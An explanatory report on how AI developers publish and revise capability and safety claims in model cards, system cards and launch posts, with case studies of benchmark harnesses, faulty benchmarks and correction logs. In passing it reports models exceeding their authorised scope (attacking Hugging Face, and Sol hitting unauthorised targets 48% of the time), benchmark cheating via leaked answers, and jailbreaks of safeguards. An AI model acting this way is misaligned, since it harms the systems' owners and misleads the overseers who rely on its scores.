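# How AI developers disclose safety and capability claims and keep them current

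## What developers claim about their models, and how a claim goes out of date

AI developers, the companies that train large models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, publish claims about what their models can do and how safe they are. Many of these claims appear in a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Researchers proposed the format in 2019. For their largest models, developers tend to write a system card, a longer report that covers the model as deployed, including its safety tests and safeguards. Some later publish an addendum, a separate document that supplements the card. Claims also appear in launch posts, risk reports, legal filings, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and the packaging of products that contain AI. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that regulators,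 researchers and businesses that build on these models increasingly treat the published test results as evidence.

A developer's claim about a model describes it at one point in time. After release, the developer keeps changing the product, and outsiders keep learning more about it. A claim is out of date when it no longer describes the system in use, or when the test behind it turns out to be faulty. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) write in *AI Transparency Atlas* that developers rarely revise their documentation, even after major capability updates and safety interventions, and that version numbering is ad hoc or absent. They offer this as an observation; their scoring measured how complete the documentation was for 50 models and did not track revisions over time.

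### The model and the system around it

Strictly speaking, a model is its weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. But almost everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude is using more than the weights. The developer puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Separate and usually smaller AI systems, called classifiers, screen requests and answers for misuse. A router selects which model handles a request, and tools let the model search the web or run code. Abraham and Bucknall sort later changes by whether they happen in the weights, in these surrounding components, or in the product a person uses. The product is a separate category because a chatbot can behave differently from the same model reached through an API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests.

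Whether a claim about a model's capabilities is true can depend on the safeguards around the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's early data showed that this did not happen in more than 95% of Fable sessions. In Anthropic's cyber tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. The statement "this model can exploit software vulnerabilities" was therefore true of Mythos 5 but, under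 those test conditions, false of Fable 5.

It can also be hard to tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that is meant never to refer to another. An alias is a stable name that the provider can redirect from one snapshot to the next. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that identifiers like the latter are aliases. Even the specialists Abraham and Bucknall list `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias in one passage, but say in another that Anthropic's identifiers are fixed from that generation onward.

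The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists releases or updates of the snapshot behind `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. Through June the alias pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but the August entry describes it as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, so the alias's definition had changed too. Abraham and Bucknall found from DeepSeek's release notes that the Chinese developer kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Readers therefore need the date of a `deepseek-chat` test result to tell which model produced it.

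Even a model snapshot can behave slightly differently over time. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model identifier, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can change, and that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

### Capability claims and safety claims

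A capability claim describes what a model can do, usually with a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026 for its flagship model, includes dozens of these claims, such as scores of 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 57.9% on a test of work in a computer terminal.

Safety claims take more varied forms. Some are rates. For example, one of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Other claims place a model above or below one of the developer's own danger thresholds, such as "High" or "Critical" in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI judged that Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

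Capability claims and safety claims on the same page often describe different systems. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, came from a run without production safeguards, but the version OpenAI released refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. A threshold claim such as "Below High" is largely a capability claim used as a safety claim. It means that testers did not get the model to do certain dangerous things, and it no longer holds if someone else gets the model to do them.

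### Five ways a claim fails

Some figures are wrong, or at least unsettled, on the day they appear. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra launch post. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of false output on an internal OpenAI test, was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% by 5:20 that afternoon, and 4.2% again the next day. The mathematics benchmark score listed for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and the post now gives 87.8% again. Not every edit favored Astra. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising because test configurations are still changing in the last days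 before a launch, but he wanted companies to say what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a number. That request seems right, because a reader of the 2% figure had no way to know how it differed from the 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that Astra's system card did not even give the number of test items.

A correct figure can also go out of date because the developer changes the system it describes. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed the component of GPT-5.4 that processes images and said in its changelog that some image tasks might improve, but it didn't rename the model. That change was public and dated. A silent update affects a deployed system's behaviour without any public link to a named version and date. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a system changed at all. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would hand over "most requests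 related to biology and chemistry" to the older model. For biology, a later Anthropic help page refers to a large fraction of the queries that Anthropic considers dual-use. The second wording sounds narrower, but it isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic retuned the classifiers or only described them more carefully.

A capability claim can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because better tools or prompting can improve its performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before Astra, on a set of puzzle games. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old material, used compaction, which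 summarises a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. A higher game score is harmless, but better tools or prompting can also reveal a dangerous skill that a developer had claimed the model *lacked*, in which case the original score would have been falsely reassuring.

A claim may go out of date because the test behind it proves faulty, as happened with SWE-bench Pro (discussed below). New attacks and incidents may also change the risk while every published number stays accurate. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Three days later, Anthropic suspended both products under a US government directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026),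 Anthropic said it understood that the directive arose from a reported method of bypassing the safeguards. The bug-bounty report was still accurate about what those testers had found, but it gave less reason for confidence than before.

An incident can also lead a developer to publish new findings about a model already on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI published Sol's figure in the announcement of its successor, when Sol had been on sale for eight weeks.

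### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so it is not just the share of games solved. On the day Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results, 62.7% and 99.9%.

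The difference was in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can access, keep and use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness that gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories, much like OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

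| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores vary a great deal with effort in the Standard column and hardly at all in the other. The table may also explain one of the edits that Forlini noticed. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on this benchmark, which is ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort. The published post gave the higher figure, from a lower effort setting. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort.

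ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model achieves with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI prefers settings like the Provider Adapter's because they match how ChatGPT and its coding product run, and that is a fair argument when a customer is deciding what to buy. But OpenAI's launch table mixed the two. It put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and mentioned the harness only in a footnote. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, concedes that TNW had repeated the unequal comparison. It gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large gain. The nearest figure for Sol with settings like the Provider Adapter's is the 38.3% from July, but that comes from the public games,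 whereas ARC Prize's headline figures for Astra come from a semi-private set.

A usable ARC-AGI-3 claim has to specify the model, harness, effort level and task set. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses on its leaderboard and labels each one.

### A benchmark withdrawn after the scores were out

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can make changes to real software projects. Its public part has 731 tasks, each with hidden tests that the model's code must pass. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for that older benchmark, but OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July.

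OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the reversal. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one repeatedly, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their review labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the estimate could well be low.

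The faults can lower or raise scores. Some hidden tests require details that the task never mentioned, and some task descriptions omit requirements or are misleading, so good solutions fail. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. Frontier models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 percentage points to a score, so the best model must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests would explain some of those passes, and copying might explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' own change histories.

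Other organisations had meanwhile adopted the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, had moved its public dashboard to it, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog and not a strong source, reports that Anthropic had cited a score of 77.8% for its Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's retraction did not change those documents. Someone who opens an older release page sees a precise percentage, with no warning unless the publisher has added one.

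### What to ask of a disclosure

Whether a disclosure stays useful depends on the answers to five questions. Which model version does the claim describe, and can an outsider check that link (the binding)? What event or date obliges the developer to revise the claim (the update trigger)? How soon does the revision follow? Who learns of it, including people who read the old text? What history survives, whether as old copies or as a change log (a dated list of changes)?

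A page can do well on one of these and badly on another. OpenAI's August entry for `chat-latest` is dated, public and still posted alongside the earlier entries, but it does not identify the new snapshot or describe how its behaviour differs from the last one's. It is also on a page written for programmers, which ChatGPT users have little reason to read. Anthropic's Fable 5 post ends with a small, dated note about a launch-day edit, which credits a partner company with some of the test material. Later readers can see from the note what changed, which they could not do from the archived copies of the Astra post.

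The form of a disclosure affects whether it can be corrected and whether its earlier wording survives. A fixed disclosure, such as a printed label or a copied file, keeps its original wording but cannot be corrected. A pointer, such as a web link or a QR code, leads to information kept elsewhere, which the developer can correct or overwrite in a minute. A registry is a maintained collection with an updatable record for each product or model. A correction there reaches everyone who looks up the record, but the earlier entry survives only if the operator decides to keep it.

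## Model cards that travel with downloadable models

The developer of a downloadable model can edit the model card on its own page at any time, but people who downloaded the model before an edit may still have the old version. People who altered the model and published the result may have written their own card, or none at all.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, called a model card. Its nine authors, most of them at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. The card has nine sections. The first gives model details, such as the developer, date, version and licence, and the second covers intended uses and uses to avoid. Four sections on testing cover the factors that might affect performance, the metrics, the evaluation data and the results.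 The other three cover the training data, ethical considerations and caveats. The researchers cared most about differences in performance between groups of people. Commercial face recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and outsiders discovered this only after the systems were in use.

The section on uses to avoid was inspired by warning labels on food and toys, and by the disclaimers in electronics datasheets, which describe how a component performs under different test conditions. The comparison helps explain the format's appeal, but a model, unlike a toy, can change after the developer writes its card. The developer can release a new model under the old name, and someone else can retrain the old model and pass it on.

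Mitchell and colleagues dealt with updating mainly through the example of Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version of its model did poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did better. The researchers put the results for both versions in one card and concluded that developers should update a card with each new model release. They also wanted the card to explain how a version differs from earlier ones, so that readers can match known bugs to the right version.

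They therefore expected a card to be updated with a new release. That would not have helped readers of the SWE-bench Pro scores, because the models stayed the same and the test turned out to be faulty. The proposal also gave nobody the power to enforce an update. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they thought it unlikely that standards could soon rule out misleading cards. They recommended using cards alongside other checks, including third-party audits.

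### A text file with a history

Hugging Face is the largest public host of downloadable models, and much of what researchers know about model cards in practice comes from it. Each model has a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history. The card is a text file called README.md in that folder. Its top lines hold structured metadata, such as the licence and languages, and the rest appears on the model's web page.

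*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) explains that each saved set of changes in a model's history is a commit, which may touch the card, the weights, the settings or all of them. A developer can also attach a tag, such as v1.0, to a commit so that users can always retrieve that exact version. The history of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct includes edits to both the card and the configuration files.

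A model card in a repository is better for tracking claims than an ordinary web page. When a developer corrects a figure, the old wording normally stays in the history with a date. The card and the weights share the repository, so someone who knows which commit a company installed can look up the card from that commit. Hosting services also compute content hashes, which identify files by their contents. But sharing a repository ties the card to the weights only weakly, because a developer can replace the weights without changing the card, and a reader of the current page would have to check the commits to notice.

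Tags would make this easier, but few developers have used them. Castaño and colleagues collected data on about 380,000 models in November 2023 and found only a little over 550 with tagged releases. Some of those tags only marked steps in a training run. Hugging Face now hosts roughly six times as many models, so the share may have changed.

### What happens to the card in a copy

Many people who download a model publish an altered version. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or quantize it (store its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on smaller computers). The altered version usually gets its own repository and card. Whoever uploads it may paste in the original card, shorten it, let a software tool write a new one, or include no card. A metadata tag can name the original model, but it doesn't copy later corrections from the original card to the new one.

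Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 models derived from IBM's Granite 3.1, in a family tree of five generations. If IBM corrected its model card, only one of the family's 147 repositories would change. Deleting the original model wouldn't remove the others.

In a study of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues found that when one model was derived from another, its card was on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appeared only in cards for fine-tuned models and for adapters, which are small add-ons to a model's weights. The researchers suspect that it comes from the software packages people use to make them.

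Card length is a crude measure. A short card that names the parent model and links to its card may serve readers better than a long one copied from the parent, because the original developer can still correct the linked text. Laufer and colleagues did not check whether safety warnings in particular carried over.

They did find, though, that the child had a different licence in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, mostly changing from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Where derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of the Gemma agreement. If people drop terms they are required to pass on, they will probably drop optional safety text too.

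If a modified model's card is copied in full from the base model, its claims still describe the base model. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and quantization can lower its accuracy, so the base model's scores may not hold for the modified model. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a comparison of popular and unpopular models on Hugging Face, recommends that a quantized model's card state the compression method, the base model and the expected trade-off between efficiency and quality. Readers would then at least know that the base model's scores need checking.

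Some connections between models don't appear in the family tree. Developers often train a model on text that another model generated, or on another model's evaluations of its answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, call this hidden heritage because cards rarely disclose it in any standard way. The new model may have inherited the other model's refusal behaviour or faults, and corrections to the other model's card don't reach the new model's users. As future work, Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms pass heritage information along through each round of fine-tuning and that developers sign their cards cryptographically.

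### What surveys of cards have found

The best-known survey of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It examined 74,970 repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them. Later counts found cards in a much higher share of repositories. Bajcsy and Keyrouz of NIST, the US standards institute, downloaded the platform's cards in December 2025 and found 753,881 models without one (*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, 2026).

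| Study | Date of sample | Models | Share with a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 | 42.8% |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million | 67.0% |
| Bajcsy and Keyrouz | December 2025 | 2.31 million | 67.3% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | 99.6% |

A file can count as a card in these figures even if it contains almost nothing. The shortest card Laufer and colleagues found was 11 characters long. Bajcsy and Keyrouz discarded 14 enormous files that contained model weights instead of documentation.

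Liang and colleagues searched the 2022 cards for keywords to see which sections had any content. They found something on training in 74.3% of the cards, but on limitations in only 17.4% and on evaluation in only 15.4%. The figures were higher for the 100 most downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. Some of the limitations were guesses based on an older model, not test results. For example, one card included the sensible caution that its model might have the biases of BERT, the older language model it was built on.

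Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. Nearly all had model cards, and 376 had what the researchers classed as safety-specific fields. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for how people may use the model. The researchers also searched the models' documentation for keywords based on a NIST list of risks. They found keywords for information security in the documentation of 288 models, and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards in the documentation of 256.

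These are counts of mentions, so they probably overstate how many cards contain a checkable safety claim. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers that don't describe the tests, the failures found or the conditions under which safeguards fail. A warning that the model "may generate harmful content" rarely goes out of date, but it gives readers little information.

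Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for them on its website, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Someone who downloads a Qwen model could easily never learn that the policy exists.

Popular models have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* gives a median of 451 words for the most downloaded group, against 230 to 240 for unpopular models. But within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety-related keywords. In small samples, Bajcsy and Keyrouz similarly found that models whose cards used more of the vocabulary of a draft documentation standard had somewhat more downloads, but that this correlation disappeared among the most popular models. Among widely used models, the developer's habits seem to matter more than the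 number of users, since Meta's and Google's cards mention safety far more often than Qwen's.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. In the first batch of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29%, while the control group showed no significant change. The follow-up period for the first batch included Thanksgiving, which may have hidden an effect, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that developers would gain much by writing a card. The experiment did not test whether keeping a card up to date has any benefit for them.

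### How often developers edit their cards

There appears to be no published study of how often developers edit a card after upload, or of what they change. Liang and colleagues list frequent updating among the advantages of cards over academic papers, but did not measure it. The nearest evidence covers commits of all kinds, not just card edits. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) reports a mean gap between commits of 52.6 days and a median of 27 minutes. Half of all commits therefore come within 27 minutes of the previous one, probably while the developer is still setting up the repository. Some repositories also save the weights automatically at every training step, which makes them look more carefully maintained than they are.

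Castaño and colleagues came closer to an answer by having a language model sort more than 200,000 commits by type, including changes to documentation for users. But they didn't give the language model the edited text of the cards, because they expected it to add cost and redundant material. Their categories therefore can't separate a corrected safety claim from an added citation. They also found that tagged releases tend to bundle significant changes, particularly to documentation. Developers who issue tagged releases seem to update the card when they do, much as Mitchell and colleagues wanted, but few developers issue them.

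The "dynamic updates" in Bajcsy and Keyrouz's title are updates to the template for new cards. Bajcsy and Keyrouz leave updating old cards to future work. A study of edits to cards looks feasible, since the commit histories are public. Researchers could pick a known event, such as a published attack on a model, and see how many cards in that model's family changed afterwards and how soon.

### Having software write the card

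If model cards are out of date because nobody has time to write them, software could write them instead. NVIDIA describes one such tool in *How to Automate AI Model Documentation with the NVIDIA MCG Toolkit*. The user provides a link to a repository, and the tool downloads the contents and sorts them into documentation, settings and code. It then searches this material for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, along with guidance on what each field of the card should contain. The tool validates the model's answers and puts them into a template, producing an overview and four shorter cards, one each on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security.

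In NVIDIA's own tests, the tool filled 91% of fields, and 76% of the filled fields were correct, so about 69% of all fields were both filled and correct. When NVIDIA removed the documentation files from the repositories of five models, the tool filled 61% of the fields, and 28% of the filled fields that could be verified were correct. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 76%, which covers every filled field.

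Even so, the second test is discouraging. Unless the verifiable fields were very different from the others, more than half of what the tool filled in without documentation was wrong, although NVIDIA says that it marks gaps as "not found" and doesn't guess. Derivatives uploaded without a card also lack documentation, and they are where a generated card would be most useful.

NVIDIA scored the generated cards against the source documentation, so a card counts as accurate even if it repeats a score from a faulty benchmark in the developer's old card. The tool takes only about a minute to run, so it can shorten the delay between a change in the code and a change in the card, but it cannot detect that a test was faulty or that a new attack works.

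Automating model cards works better when the software measures what it reports. In the 2022 survey, 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact matched the template of two automated training tools, which track the emissions of the training they run. An equivalent tool for safety would have to rerun the safety tests on each new version, which takes much more work than summarising a repository.

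Oracle has already built NVIDIA's tool into its AI cloud service. The tool's performance figures still come from NVIDIA itself, but *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for automatically generated model and data cards, could let outsiders compare such tools.

### Linking the card to a record of hazards

Another remedy is to add a running record of what has gone wrong since release. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that includes such a record. They work at Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, and they borrowed from how the software industry handles security flaws. A publicly known flaw normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so the researcher who found it, the vendor that fixed it and the companies that use the program can all refer to it by the same number. A companion format, VEX,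 lets a vendor state whether a given flaw affects a given product.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues want the same for safety hazards, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a system's intended purpose and scope. Each hazard would have an identifier consisting of ASH (for AI Safety Hazard), the year of discovery and a running number. The card would list the hazards and their fixes, and a machine-readable format modelled on VEX would record them.

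They illustrate the process with an invented health chatbot, whose card is at version 1.2. Monitoring picks up a rise in complaints, and a review finds that users can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team decides that this is a new variant of a known hazard and assigns it the number ASH-2025-0142. Engineers make a filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and use the system prompt to tell the chatbot to defer to a medical professional when wellness trends come up. After testing and deploying the fix, the company publishes version 1.3 of the card, dated 23 July 2025. A new change log entry gives the hazard number, summarises the fix and lists the parts of the card that changed.

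That is far more than most readers of a model card get, but even this made-up log has gaps. It skips from version 1.0 to 1.2. The link to the incident report works only inside the company, and the entry doesn't include when the problem began, so outsiders can't tell how long users were at risk.

Hazard numbers also differ from CVE numbers because no central body coordinates them yet. The CVE programme coordinates its numbering so that one flaw normally has one number across the industry. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would prefer a central body for hazards too, and had suggested a committee in an earlier paper. Until one exists, they would let each company number its own hazards, which they admit could produce overlapping identifiers and confusion. Two companies could both issue ASH-2025-0001 for unrelated problems, or give the same jailbreak different numbers. People could then no longer look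 up a number to find out who else has the problem, which is a large part of a CVE number's usefulness.

Developers would also have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a hazard. The statement of scope is partly meant to exclude problems that the developer does not intend or is unable to resolve, so a developer could shorten its list of hazards by narrowing the scope. Calling a hazard "fixed" would also mean less than it does in software, where a patch can often remove the faulty code, because a filter tuned to celebrity names may miss the next way of disguising the same question.

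The paper responds to three objections that companies might raise. The first is that the cards would give away secrets to competitors. The paper responds that the basic design of AI models is already widely known and that a card need not reveal a company's key strategic components. The second is that a public list of hazards would help attackers. The paper recommends that developers publish the general nature of a hazard and share working exploits only through trusted channels. The third is the extra work, which the paper proposes to automate. Scripts would collect version numbers, settings and test results each time a developer builds the system, and would produce a signed card for that release. A customer's software could then refuse to install a system whose card lists a hazard without the status of its fix. This would give developers a commercial reason to update the card, which Mitchell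 and colleagues' proposal did not do. But someone still has to recognise a new hazard, number it and write it up, and the next build, which would produce the new card, may be months away.

The idea could be more useful for downloadable models than the chatbot example suggests. With a shared public database of hazards, a derivative's card would only need to name its base model and version. Users could then look up newly discovered hazards without waiting for anyone to edit a copied card. The proposed card lists a system's models by version, but the shared database is among the plans for further work.

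Red Hat itself has adopted part of the proposal by introducing a system card for Ask Red Hat, its chatbot for subscribers. The authors have also published a data format and sample code for others to use. According to Red Hat's announcement, the card covers the chatbot's main components, data sources, intent and scope. The announcement doesn't mention ASH numbers, so it is evidence that a company can write the description, but not that it can keep the running record.

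## Anthropic's system cards: dated documents with a list of corrections

Anthropic publishes its system cards as PDFs of about 150 to more than 300 pages. It corrects them after release and lists the corrections in a change log on the second page. Hugging Face automatically records every edit to a model card in a commit history, whereas Anthropic's logs depend on an employee writing down what changed. The entries in Anthropic's logs are in plain language, though, and sometimes give a reason for the change.

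### What Anthropic has corrected

The change logs of five Anthropic system cards contain 32 entries in total, counting only the main bullet points. The five are the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and the *System Card* (2026) for each of four later releases: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 with Mythos 5.

| Card | Latest entry | Typing and layout | Scores | Statements of fact | Additions | Changed system | Total |
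|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 5 December 2025 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Mythos Preview | 8 April 2026 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3 June 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 25 June 2026 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| All five | | 11 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 32 |

Some entries would fit in more than one column. A wrong benchmark or product name on a result counts here as a statement of fact, because readers would attribute the result to the wrong benchmark or product. Only one of the five additions is a new test result, for Opus 4.5 on the WebArena benchmark. The others are two links, a credit to an outside contributor, and a paragraph in which Anthropic confirms that it still doesn't train on the model's written reasoning.

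Most of the factual corrections are small. The only entry for Opus 4.8, for example, changes "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test. A more important correction concerns alignment risk, the risk that a model causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions. For 16 days, the summary at the front of the Fable 5 card gave this risk as "low", while the detailed section gave Anthropic's actual judgement, "very low". The mistake overstated Anthropic's estimate of the risk, but it was in the part of the 319-page document that people are most likely to read.

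Anthropic also makes its corrections soon after publication. It made its four changes to the Mythos Preview card the day after the card's date, although a personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, also lists corrections on 14 April. The Opus 4.6 log covers the longest period, four weeks. Anthropic appears to be proofreading launch reports rather than keeping product descriptions up to date.

All three corrected scores are for Opus 4.6, and all went down. Anthropic lowered one from 70.7% to 70.6% without giving a reason. It lowered the other two after improving the software that detects when a model cheats, for example by finding a leaked answer online. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, three newly detected cases lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

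The third was BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. For a single copy of the model, Anthropic marked three answers wrong without rerunning the test, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. It rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, so the other points on the chart may still include undetected cheating. For several copies working together, it flagged 11 answers, blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a similar entry from the same day, which removes nine answers from the single-copy score, lowering it from 74.72% to 74.01%.

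The figures changed only because Anthropic graded the same models' answers more strictly. Because Anthropic printed the old and new figures together, someone who finds 83.97% in an article can look up why the card now gives a different number. OpenAI gave readers of the Astra launch post no such explanation when it changed the hallucination rate.

### Three corrections in detail

ARC-AGI-1 is an earlier benchmark in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. The solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported that it had trained the model only on the benchmark's public training set. On 24 November 2025, it corrected the card to say that it had combined the public training and test puzzles, reshuffled them, and trained on a split containing puzzles from both.

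The card's chart had shown scores on the public test set, so some of the puzzles may have been in the training data. Anthropic replaced those scores with ones that the ARC Prize Foundation had reported on its semi-private set, which Anthropic had not trained on. The entry also contains a note that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set, which is hard to reconcile with the entry's description of the old chart unless the note refers only to the new chart or to numbers in the text. The old scores aren't in the log, so readers can't see how much difference the extra training may have made. Outsiders would have struggled to find this error because they can't inspect Anthropic's training data.

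The Mythos Preview card has a chapter of impressions, which includes model outputs that Anthropic's staff found striking or amusing. Anthropic removed one quotation a day later because Claude Opus 4.6 had written it, so a small part of the card's evidence about Mythos Preview's character had come from another model. Few readers could have noticed, because Anthropic had given only a limited group of partners access to Mythos Preview. The log doesn't identify the quotation, so anyone who had copied an anecdote from the card would have to compare the two versions to find out whether it was the misattributed one.

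On the same day, Anthropic corrected its summary of an outside group's assessment of the model's welfare to match the latest version of the report by that group, Eleos AI Research. The summary had been out of date when Anthropic published the card.

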